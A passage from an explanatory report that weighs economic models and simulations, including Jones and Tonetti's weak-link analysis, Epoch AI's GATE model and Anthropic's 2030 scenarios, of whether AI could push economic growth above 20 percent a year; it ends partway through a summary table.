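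The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers several outcomes possible. Progress could level off, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely because it sees no slowdown yet. Efficiency could keep rising while people still choose the direction of research, so that 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI could improve itself without people. Anthropic places itself on the second path, where research could move almost as fast as under full automation for a long time.

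### From better AI software to higher GDP

GDP growth might not accelerate even if AI software improved faster every year, because the skills that help AI improve its own software may not be the ones that help a hospital or a building company. Cunningham and colleagues call the first set narrow capabilities and the second broad capabilities. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for AI to keep improving its own software, and developers can improve them quickly because computers can check the results. Progress on broad capabilities may require data from workplaces, which better algorithms can't create by themselves.

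Broad capabilities accelerate only if the software loop is strong enough to outweigh any decline in how much each software improvement helps the rest of the economy. Suppose each 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 1.2 percent, while the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities shrinks by 0.3 percent. The difference is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress in broad capabilities slows down even while software progress speeds up.

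Each doubling of software efficiency could have only a small effect on GDP, even if that effect didn't shrink with later doublings. If software became a thousand times as efficient in three years, its efficiency would have doubled about ten times. If each doubling raised world output by 1.5 percent, the total gain would be 16 percent, or about 5 percent a year. Raising output by 20 percent a year would require a gain of 5.6 percent from each doubling. Early doublings may add much less than that while firms are still reorganising around the AI they already have, and while there are too few machines for additional AI workers to use.

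Better software can also raise GDP indirectly by making it worthwhile to invest in more computing. This economic loop already exists on a small scale inside AI companies, where better models bring in revenue and investment that the companies spend on chips and on developing better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops through the wider economy to be slower, and AI has so far added little to GDP relative to its capabilities. Software progress could therefore accelerate for years before world output does. The delay would be shorter if AI quickly learned the broad skills that firms need and people built chips and power stations fast enough to put those skills to use.

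## What could hold growth below 20 percent

Even if AI could do most work better than people, growth might stay in single digits. Work that still needs people might limit total output, customers might spend their extra income on things machines don't make, or power stations and factories might take too long to build. Some of these obstacles could prevent 20 percent growth, while others would only delay it or end it early.

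### How weak links cap output

A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after. Nursing is then a weak link. A production function with two kinds of task shows how much such links can hold back a whole economy:

Y = (0.5 × M^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

M is the output of tasks that machines do, H is the output of tasks that still need people, and both start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1) / σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. A ρ of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, within the usual range of estimates for capital and labour in the United States.

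Because ρ is negative, M^ρ shrinks towards zero as M grows. A tenfold rise in M raises total output 2.1-fold, and a hundredfold rise raises it 2.7-fold. No rise in M can increase output more than 2.9-fold (0.5^(1/−0.65)). If the economy reached that ceiling in ten years, it would grow by about 11 percent a year. If machines did 90 percent of tasks instead of half, the ceiling would be 35-fold, and reaching it in ten years would mean growth of about 43 percent a year.

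These ceilings assume that workers and capital stay in their current tasks. If machines did half of all tasks at practically no cost, the people and buildings used for those tasks could move to the other half. H would then double, and the ceiling would rise from 2.9-fold to 5.8-fold. The table shows the ceilings with and without such moves, and the average yearly growth if the economy reached them in ten years. It includes a lower elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer.

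| Tasks with unlimited output | Elasticity 0.6, workers stay | Elasticity 0.6, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.9-fold, 11% | 5.8-fold, 19% | 1.3-fold, 3% | 2.7-fold, 10% |
| 75 percent | 8.4-fold, 24% | 34-fold, 42% | 1.8-fold, 6% | 7.2-fold, 22% |
| 90 percent | 35-fold, 43% | 345-fold, 79% | 2.7-fold, 10% | 27-fold, 39% |

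Averaging 20 percent growth for a decade requires unlimited output in about half of all tasks in the most favourable case. That share rises to nearly 99 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and workers don't move from one task to another.

Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 partly because the usual estimates measure how easily capital and labour replace each other, and one task should be harder to replace with another. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3 percent in recent years, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. But these statistics date from 2024, so they miss most of the recent boom in data centres.

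How easily displaced workers could change jobs depends on which tasks remain. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that if AI automated only remote jobs, most of the remaining ones would require physical action. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited output of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth if the output of all other work stayed the same. If the displaced office workers were just as productive in physical and personal work, GDP would rise by nearly 80 percent, or 6 percent a year over a decade. An accountant can't become an electrician or a nurse in a few months, so the gain over ten years would probably fall between these two estimates.

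A simpler calculation gives a similarly modest result. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only about 20 percent, or less than 2 percent a year over a decade. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that AI just doubles productivity in those sectors and does nothing for construction, hospitality or care, and capable robots would make both assumptions wrong.

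### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how weak links have shaped growth so far. They used US statistics on output, labour and capital in private business from 1950 to 2023, and separate figures for agriculture and four other industries. No agency records which tasks machines do, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

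From these figures, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers improved at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Better machines for tasks already automated would have added little, because the tasks still done by workers would have limited output.

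Jones and Tonetti then project growth with a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

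In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, so growth must pass 20 percent between 2040 and 2060.

Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary, and the historical estimates depend heavily on how fast automation is assumed to have been. If private business had automated half as fast as the AI tool estimated, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

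The slow scenario is also closer to explosive growth than it looks. Growth explodes in this model if the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

strength = (0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / g

Here 0.5 is the percentage by which workers improve each year, x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is initial output growth in percent. With x at 1.7, g at 3 and σ at 0.3, the strength is just under 1. Raising σ to 0.5 makes it 1.3, and growth would eventually explode. Even at Jones and Tonetti's strength of 0.95, growth would climb to 19 percent a year in the very long run, but so slowly that people alive today would hardly notice the acceleration.

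### What changes when automation is complete

Weak links limit output only while some essential tasks still need people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do everything, so people who expect explosive growth and people who stress weak links disagree mainly about whether and when machines will reach that point.

Near-complete automation isn't enough by itself to sustain 20 percent growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* shows that growth can stay steady, with capital earning well under 100 percent of income, even when machines do almost everything. If 5 percent of tasks could never be automated and σ were 0.3, unlimited output in the other 95 percent would raise total output only 3.6-fold if workers stayed in their current tasks. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks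 that people will probably do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation sooner and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post quotes 13 percent by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, while the March 2026 version of their paper shows 9.6 percent. Both figures are below 20 percent.

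The date when fast growth begins depends more on how quickly machines take over tasks than on whether they ever take over all of them. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow scenario in three ways: machines eventually do every task, 3 percent of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth was practically the same in all three for 75 years. Fast growth could therefore still come soon even if people always do a few essential tasks, provided that machines take over most of the other tasks quickly and workers can move.

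*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the importance economists give to weak links. Past data can't resolve the disagreement, because no earlier machine could learn most new tasks without a redesign. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* warns that a model becomes less reliable the further economists take it from the conditions it was built to explain. This warning applies both to models of full automation and to projections that assume AI will spread like the machines of 1950 to 2023.

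### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, but they doubt that the necessary conditions will hold in the next 10 to 15 years. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. The output would need buyers, and firms would have to be willing to invest in producing it. The economy would have to avoid losing value to AI-driven cyber incidents. AI would also have to automate research and make technology improve explosively.

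Moll and Imas say all five conditions must hold. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be only 17 percent. But the conditions probably aren't independent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect obstacles to fast growth to become serious or trivial together, because AI that can overcome one is more likely to overcome the others. If the five conditions always held or failed together, the chance would stay at 70 percent.

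The condition about research may also be unnecessary if machines are cheap and productive enough, as Trammell and Korinek found. But chips and robots get cheaper largely because people improve them, so getting machines to that point still depends on research.

Research is also getting harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites an estimate that US research productivity halves every 13 years, and a finding by the economist Thomas Philippon that total factor productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If that pattern continued, AI might raise the yearly amount, but the growth rate would fall again as the economy got larger. One reply is that the constant amounts could result from slow growth in the number of human researchers, and that AI could expand the research workforce much faster.

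Slow adoption by firms is the main threat to fast automation, though AI agents and new firms could shorten the delay. Cyberattacks are also a risk. Jones notes that breaking one link in a chain can do great economic damage, and gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. But even a severe attack would lower output only once and leave later growth intact. To reduce growth from 25 to 20 percent, attacks would have to destroy about 4 percent of the economy's productive capacity every year. Attacks are more likely to slow automation by leading firms to give AI less access to their systems.

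### Spending on work that people want people to do

Some goods and services lose their value if a machine produces them. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for decades, yet people still pay to watch human tournaments. Many people also prefer a human therapist or teacher. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of baristas, who earn over $17 an hour in Washington, DC, although machines can already pour coffee. Their pay is high because other work in the city is productive and well-off customers like being served by a person.

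This preference slows measured growth through prices. Real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each good, weighted by how much people spend on it. When machines make a good very cheap, people usually buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it, so its rapid growth counts for less. This has happened with televisions, while health care and child care now take up a larger share of household budgets.

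Suppose people initially spend 80 percent of their income on goods that machines can make and 20 percent on services that only people can provide. Output of the goods grows by 40 percent a year, output of the services doesn't grow, and the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.6. Total output then grows by 30 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the sixth and only 12 percent in the tenth, by which time people spend only about 30 percent of their income on machine-made goods. Over the ten years, total output still rises to 6.7 times its original level, an average growth rate of 21 percent a year.

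In this case, growth starts fast, and the shift in spending later ends it. If people instead started by spending half of their income on human services, growth would begin at about 17 percent and then decline. Growth therefore depends heavily on the share of income that people already spend on things they would refuse to buy from a machine, and nobody has measured that share well. People who say they want a human teacher might change their minds if a machine taught better at a hundredth of the price.

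Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that 5 to 10 percent of tasks are ones people would value only if other people did them, and that the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and others is 0.7. Output could then rise more than a thousandfold before the limited supply of human services stopped its growth. They consider a share of 25 percent and an elasticity of one-third pessimistic, but even then output would rise eightfold, which over eight years would average 30 percent growth a year.

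However, the 5 to 10 percent is their judgement, not a measurement. The eightfold figure also assumes that everyone who loses other work moves into human services; if nobody did, output would only double. But this move should be easier than going from office work to being an electrician, because many people could learn to serve coffee or keep an elderly person company.

### Who buys the output

Another objection is that automation takes wages from people who are also customers. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that an economy built on mass-market production must therefore decline once automation has replaced enough jobs.

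This argument is right in the following example. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 60 and spend all of it, while owners of capital receive 40, spend 20 and invest 20. AI then triples output to 300, and the labour share falls from 60 to 20 percent. Workers still receive 60, and owners now receive 240. If owners still spend half their income and invest the other half, their purchases make up for the workers' smaller share, and all 300 units are sold.

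The result therefore depends on whether owners invest 120, six times as much as before. That is 40 percent of output, about the share that some East Asian countries have invested. Owners will build factories only if they expect to sell what those factories make. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that if owners kept building capital without enough consumers, profits would collapse and the new capital would resemble China's empty "ghost cities". If owners saved money but firms didn't borrow it to invest, sales would fall, and then production would too.

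Governments can do a lot about such a shortfall. They could tax owners and give the money to everyone else, who would spend a larger share of it than the owners would, and central banks could lower interest rates to encourage investment. The Foundation for American Innovation itself expects demand to match supply in the long run because governments and central banks can correct temporary shortfalls. Redistribution large enough to close the gap would still need political agreement, and several years of argument could delay fast growth.

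A financial crash could also delay investment. The Korea Times puts spending on the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, much of it financed by debt and high share prices, and predicts a crash that would hurt retirement savings and consumer confidence. The data centres would still be there after a crash, but investors might not fund more for years.

### How fast the physical economy can double

At 20 percent growth, an economy doubles its output every 3.8 years, and at 30 percent every 2.6 years. Unless each tonne of steel and each unit of electricity yields much more value, the supply of both must double about as quickly. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could make this possible by setting off an industrial expansion. Once machines can do physical work, robots can build factories that make more robots, and a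 shortage of workers no longer limits production.

Past expansions give a rough idea of what is possible. The table's solar figure is based on statistics from the International Renewable Energy Agency, the robot figure on counts by the International Federation of Robotics, and the electricity figures on the Energy Institute's yearly review.

| What grew | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips | Recent years | 10 months |
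| World solar power capacity | 2015–2024 | About 3 years |
| China's electricity generation | 2000–2010 | About 6 years |
| Industrial robots in use worldwide | 2017–2023 | About 6 years |
| Japan's total output | 1950–1973 | About 8 years |
| World electricity generation | 2000–2023 | About 25 years |

Solar power and AI chips have grown by at least 20 percent a year, but both started small and drew workers, materials and money from a much larger economy. Solar panels still depend on mines, glassworks and power grids that grow slowly. Total electricity generation grew by only about 3 percent a year while solar power grew rapidly. For the whole economy to double in under four years, most of its large industries would have to grow as fast as young industries do.

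The nearest precedent for such growth in a large, rich country is the American war economy, in which real GDP grew by 17 to 19 percent in each year from 1941 to 1943, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. But the country began with millions of unemployed people and idle factories, the government bought much of the output, and growth slowed sharply in 1944. Robots could in principle supply extra labor, as the unemployed did then, and would keep doing so as long as factories could make more of them.

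China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and grew by about 15 percent in some years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth requires only doubling the higher figure, with AI to help. However, it requires tripling the rate that China sustained. China was also catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do. On the other hand, China had to train workers and move them to cities, and an economy run by robots wouldn't have to.

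Slow construction could hold growth below 20 percent. If capital takes a year to build on average, growth that would otherwise be 30 percent falls to 24 percent. By the same calculation, a delay of 2.5 years would reduce it to 20 percent. An economy that could grow by 40 percent without delays would still grow by 20 percent with an average delay of five years. The chip manufacturer TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. If all capital took that long, an economy could grow by 20 percent only if it could otherwise grow by a third or more. But much capital, such as vehicles and computers, takes months to make, and robots working day and night might build plants faster.

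Mining is even slower to expand. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2021 that large mines took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. An economy growing by 20 percent a year would grow more than 18-fold in that time. Much of the delay comes from exploration, permits and finance, which AI and willing governments might speed up. Firms can also recycle metals, replace scarce ones, and often expand existing mines sooner than they can open new ones. But a shortage of copper or of large transformers could still halt growth for years.

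Limits on energy and land wouldn't stop fast growth from starting, but they would end it within a few decades if each unit of output kept needing as much of both as it does today. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even without using energy and land more efficiently. That would take 25 years at 20 percent growth and less than 18 at 30 percent.

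People still have to build the power stations, and The Korea Times expects data centres to raise electricity prices, inflation and interest rates before the stations are ready. Higher electricity prices encourage firms to build more supply, but higher interest rates make building more expensive.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate how much production would have to depend on fixed inputs, such as land and minerals, to break the feedback between output and research. At current rates of diminishing returns to research, growth can keep accelerating if doubling everything that investment can increase raises output by at least 60 percent (an exponent of 0.68). Fixed inputs could therefore account for up to about a third of production without stopping the acceleration. But that share may change as the economy grows. If firms can't easily replace land or copper with other inputs, a growing share of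 income would go to the owners of those resources, just as it would to people doing the remaining human tasks.

### Which objections are strongest

Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine arguments against explosive growth, assuming AI can do most or all economic tasks. They rated how likely the obstacle described in each argument was to prevent such growth.

| Argument | Likelihood that it prevents explosive growth |
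|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely |
| People can't increase land, energy or capital fast enough | Unlikely |
| Some tasks take much longer to automate than others | Unlikely |
| AI systems don't reliably do what their users intend | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too difficult | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | Very unlikely |
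| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Fundamental laws of physics limit output | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation, scarce physical inputs and slow automation the strongest reasons not to be confident in explosive growth. Automation could be slow because robotics might need far more computing and data than automating office work does. If slow automation spread a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation could last at most 30 to 40 years. They also expect automating the last tasks to add the most to growth, because it would remove the final bottlenecks.

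Unreliable AI could have a similar effect if people had to supervise it or make important decisions themselves. If a quarter of tasks still needed people for this reason and the elasticity were a third, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth could plausibly fail to happen. Output would then rise eightfold, which averages 23 percent a year over ten years but only 11 percent over twenty.

They consider mismeasurement a smaller problem. One study they cite found that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. They also consider past technologies weak evidence, because electricity and computers left labour as an input that investment couldn't increase, and AI might change that.

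Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether explosive growth would happen this century, so an obstacle they consider unlikely to prevent it could still delay it by decades. Moll and Imas's claim covers only the next 10 to 15 years. Both could be right if, for example, AI could do most office work by 2035 but robots could not take over construction, mining and care until 2060.

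## Simulations that put dates on faster growth

Several research groups have built computer models of automation, investment and output that calculate growth year by year. These models can estimate how quickly growth would rise once AI does a given share of all work. To get a date, the researchers also have to enter how soon AI will be able to do that work, or how much computing it will take.

### How GATE works

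Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released one of the most detailed of these models in March 2025. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop. Investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and software, and both increase the computing available to AI. More computing lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Output then rises, and people can spend part of the increase on more computing.

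GATE measures computing in calculations, adjusted for better software. If a new method needs half as many calculations for the same result, "effective" computing doubles. At the start of 2025, the largest training run had used about 5 × 10^25 calculations, and the model's starting assumption is that AI could do 10 percent of tasks. That share stays the same until effective computing reaches about 10^30.5 calculations, then rises by roughly 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase. By default, AI can do every task at 10^36.5 calculations, a figure taken from Cotra's 2020 comparisons with the human brain and evolution.

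Developers can also get more out of a smaller AI system by letting it run longer on each problem. Under GATE's default settings, this can make up for a training run about 300 times too small, although the system may then cost up to 100,000 times as much to run. Automation can therefore begin with a training run of about 10^28 calculations, roughly 230 times as large as the largest one in early 2025.

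Once AI can do a task, the number of "digital workers" available for it depends on how much computing each one needs. A digital worker on the hardest tasks needs 10^24 calculations a year, a billion times as many as one on the easiest. At the start of 2025, the computing available for running AI would have supported only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks, but 20 billion on a task at the 30 percent mark, provided the training run was large enough for AI to learn it. Labor for the tasks that AI learns first therefore soon stops being scarce.

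Output follows a production function much like the ones economists use for today's economy:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W is the combined output of all work tasks, whether people or AI do them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. Workers whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks. A, the level of non-AI technology, stays constant.

GATE calculates how an imaginary planner, rather than firms and investors, would divide each year's output among consumption, chips, chip research, software research, and other capital. The planner maximizes the long-run value of consumption, discounts future consumption by 5 percent a year, and knows in advance how much computing power automation will require.

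### Why growth rises so early

On the default settings of Epoch AI's GATE model, growth reaches 23 percent a year in 2027. The two Epoch researchers who presented the results called this extremely unlikely, and the IMF forecasts 3.4 percent for that year. In the model, growth can pass 20 percent when AI is able to do 30 percent of tasks, but according to Epoch AI, growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), a review of published forecasts, the economist Tom Cunningham gives GATE's default result as growth of 30 percent a year by 2035.

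Partial automation has a large effect because of the production function. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of tasks, digital workers are plentiful, and human workers have all moved to the other 70 percent. Automating one more percentage point of tasks then raises output by about 2.4 percent, even with no increase in other capital. Growth of 20 percent a year therefore requires AI to take over about eight more percentage points of tasks each year. Under GATE's rule, this happens if effective computing slightly more than triples every year.

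That pace is about the same as the current trend, which the *GATE* paper puts at a tenfold increase in computing every two years, or slightly more than a tripling each year. So once automation starts, computing only has to keep growing at its recent rate for output to grow by about 20 percent a year. The 2027 date is implausible mainly because the simulation reaches that stage so soon.

The result also depends on what counts as automation. The 30 percent refers to tasks that AI is capable of doing, and the planner uses AI for them as soon as it is worthwhile. The model leaves out delays such as cleaning up old records and settling liability rules. GATE also ranks every task on a single scale of difficulty, so wiring a house differs from preparing a tax return only in how much computing it needs. If robots also need motors, joints and years of practice data, the model automates physical work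 too early.

The model's growth estimates are too low because it holds A constant, which means AI can speed up research on chips and software but not on medicines, materials or anything else. Growth therefore levels off after full automation, whereas it might keep accelerating in a model that included other research.

### Adding frictions

GATE has three optional settings that slow the simulated growth. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, because a company that pays for research rarely captures all of its value. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The third keeps workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

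With all three switched on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30 percent around full automation. Much of the difference probably comes from whether displaced workers move. At the 40 percent mark, automating another percentage point of tasks raises output by about 2.7 percent if they do and 1.7 percent if they don't.

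The uncertainty setting includes less uncertainty than its name suggests. The planner starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Once AI passes that point, the planner knows the limit doesn't exist and invests with full confidence. Real investors could be unsure for much longer, since they would learn little from AI's success at writing contracts about whether robots will be able to repair roofs.

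### The missing $25 trillion

To reach these growth rates, GATE's planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. The large AI companies spent around $200 billion in 2024, so the planner spends 125 times as much. Stargate, OpenAI's plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, would cover a fiftieth of the planner's spending for 2025.

Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and machines that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that sum every year. It can therefore be worthwhile for the planner to pay $25 trillion to get such machines sooner, even though, on default settings, doubling the number of chips in a year costs ten times the added chips' ordinary price.

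Either investors are spending far too little, or the model is wrong about what they can gain. Epoch AI treats the gap between modeled and actual spending as some evidence that current investment is too low, but can't say what causes the gap. Making the model's planner undervalue research barely changes its spending in 2025. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowers that spending from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above the actual level. The gap could also exist because investors expect regulation or high taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will be cheap.

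GATE also leaves out uncertainty about how much computing automation will take, the kind that should matter most to an investor. The model's planner may not know whether automation will stop at 30 percent, but always knows how much computing each further step takes. The *GATE* paper's own range for full automation runs from 10^33 to 10^41 calculations, a factor of 100 million. An investor who doesn't know where in that range the requirement lies has good reason to invest gradually and watch the results. The gap is therefore better evidence against the 2027 date than against investors' judgement.

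Epoch AI also tells users that GATE's predictions are not its own, and its 2025 impact report lists calibration with real-world data as work still to be done. Ege Erdil, who started the project, has said that he doesn't expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. In a comment that Cunningham quotes, he wrote that some reasonable settings produce such growth, but that his own timelines for it are longer and the model may be wrong.

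### The same model without the planner

A rough way to remove the planner's enormous spending is to keep GATE's automation rule but assume that the effective size of the largest training run grows tenfold every two years from the start of 2025. The table shows when AI would become able to do 30 percent of tasks and all tasks, for the default computing requirement and both ends of the paper's range.

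| Calculations needed for full automation | AI can do 30 percent of tasks | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 10^36.5 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 10^41 | 2037 | 2050 |

With the default requirement, the 30 percent mark moves from about 2027 to 2032. These dates assume developers make full use of longer running times, which can make digital workers very expensive at first. Without that option, every date would be five years later. Growth would then reach nearly 20 percent between about 2032 and 2037, and only if firms used AI as soon as it could do the work.

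The computing requirement matters even more than the spending. Varying it across the paper's range shifts the date of full automation by 16 years. Nobody has measured the requirement, so the estimate comes from analogies between training a machine and the learning or evolution of a brain. It has to cover surgery and plumbing as well as programming.

### Full automation in 20 years or in five

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which tasks differ in how much computing they require. AI can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially, and the tasks above it limit output.

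The time full automation takes is an assumption in these simulations. In the main scenario it takes 20 years, and growth rises roughly tenfold to about 18 percent a year, according to Cunningham. In a faster scenario it takes five years, and output doubles every four years, which is growth of 19 percent a year. Reaching full automation 15 years sooner therefore brings the fast growth forward but barely changes its rate.

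The two rates are similar because growth under full automation depends mostly on saving and on how much machines produce relative to their cost. If technology added nothing to growth, 18 percent growth at the earlier saving and depreciation rates would require yearly output equal to 92 percent of the capital stock, almost three times today's ratio. Whether the simulated economy grows by 18 percent or 8 percent therefore depends on how cheap machines are assumed to be, as well as on automation.

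Wages follow a very different path from output. While some tasks are still beyond AI, human labour is scarce and well paid. Once AI can do nearly everything, a worker can earn only about as much as a machine doing the same job, and wages fall by around 85 percent in the main scenario. Everyone still has a job in this model, which is one of its less realistic features. Political resistance to such a large pay cut could also easily slow automation before it was complete.

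Korinek and Suh also describe a scenario with no hardest task. However capable AI becomes, more complex work remains for people, so automation is never complete. If the real economy is like that, we can't date fast growth by estimating when full automation will arrive.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September 2026, models the American economy up to 2030. The model divides workers into knowledge workers, whose tasks AI can affect, and everyone else. The user enters how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates. Two more settings describe how hard it is to change jobs. The model then calculates output, wages, unemployment and the labour share.

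| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Labour share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher | 59 percent |
| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher | 56 percent |
| Extreme | 32.4 percent higher | 45 percent |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's knowledge work by 2030 and GDP is growing by 15 percent a year. Nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed. Those who keep their jobs earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, while pay in other occupations, such as nursing and electrical work, is 34 percent higher because AI makes that work scarcer relative to everything else.

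The 15 percent is the annual growth rate at the end of the period. If normal growth is 2 percent a year, nearly half of the extra output arrives in the final year. This rate is also for the United States alone, and world growth would be only about 5.5 percent if other countries kept growing by 3 percent.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and firms that adopt it quickly. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what AI was already doing.

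The model ends in 2030 mainly because it doesn't include highly capable robots, but its figures allow a rough estimate of what could happen next. Knowledge workers are 62 percent of the workforce, and workers receive 60 percent of income, so at average pay knowledge workers' labour accounts for about 37 percent of the economy. With the model's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, unlimited knowledge work would raise output 1.6-fold if everyone stayed in their present occupation, and 2.5-fold if workers and capital moved freely. Output in 2030 is already 1.3 times what it would be without AI, so the remaining gain could sustain 20 percent growth for between one and three and a half years. The period would be slightly longer because knowledge workers earn more than average. Sustaining growth above 20 percent would still require machines that do physical work.

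Even in the extreme scenario, faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because physical steps such as experiments slow research and new ideas take time to accumulate. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce the runaway growth that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound, and several reviewers also suspected it was too low.

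### AI as a tool or as an agent

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, uses a longer horizon, from 2025 to 2045, and gives research a larger role. It compares two imaginary policies. Under one, AI remains a set of specialised tools that make people more productive. Under the other, AI agents do tasks without help, at least as well as people, and can copy themselves. Sytsma runs the simulation many times with different settings because most of them are uncertain.

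The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median comparison. The average is higher because a few runs produce enormous growth, and these runs affect the size of the economy even more. A steady advantage of 3.8 points would make the economy with agents about twice as large as the one without them after 20 years, but the study reports that it is 3.6 times as large, with some runs several orders of magnitude above that.

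In simulations where AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, economic growth in 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher than with AI tools alone. Growth therefore passes 20 percent as long as the economy with tools alone isn't shrinking. Replacing a smaller share of researchers raises growth much less, as the earlier arithmetic on research speed would suggest.

Sytsma reports only differences between two economies in these results, and a median difference of 2.6 points is far from explosive growth. The results depend most on how many AI agents a given amount of computing can run and how much people invest in computing, and GATE is sensitive to the same factors. The simulation also assumes that developers solve the problem of keeping agents safe and under control, and that neither governments nor a painful transition gets in the way. It is a better guide to what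 autonomous AI might be worth than to when growth will pass 20 percent.

### What determines the dates

The table lists each model's fastest reported growth and its assumption about automation. The dates for Korinek and Suh count from 2024, when their paper appeared.

| Simulation | Assumption about automation | Fastest reported growth | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings | Complete at 10^36.5 calculations, with optimal investment | About 30 percent | 2035 |
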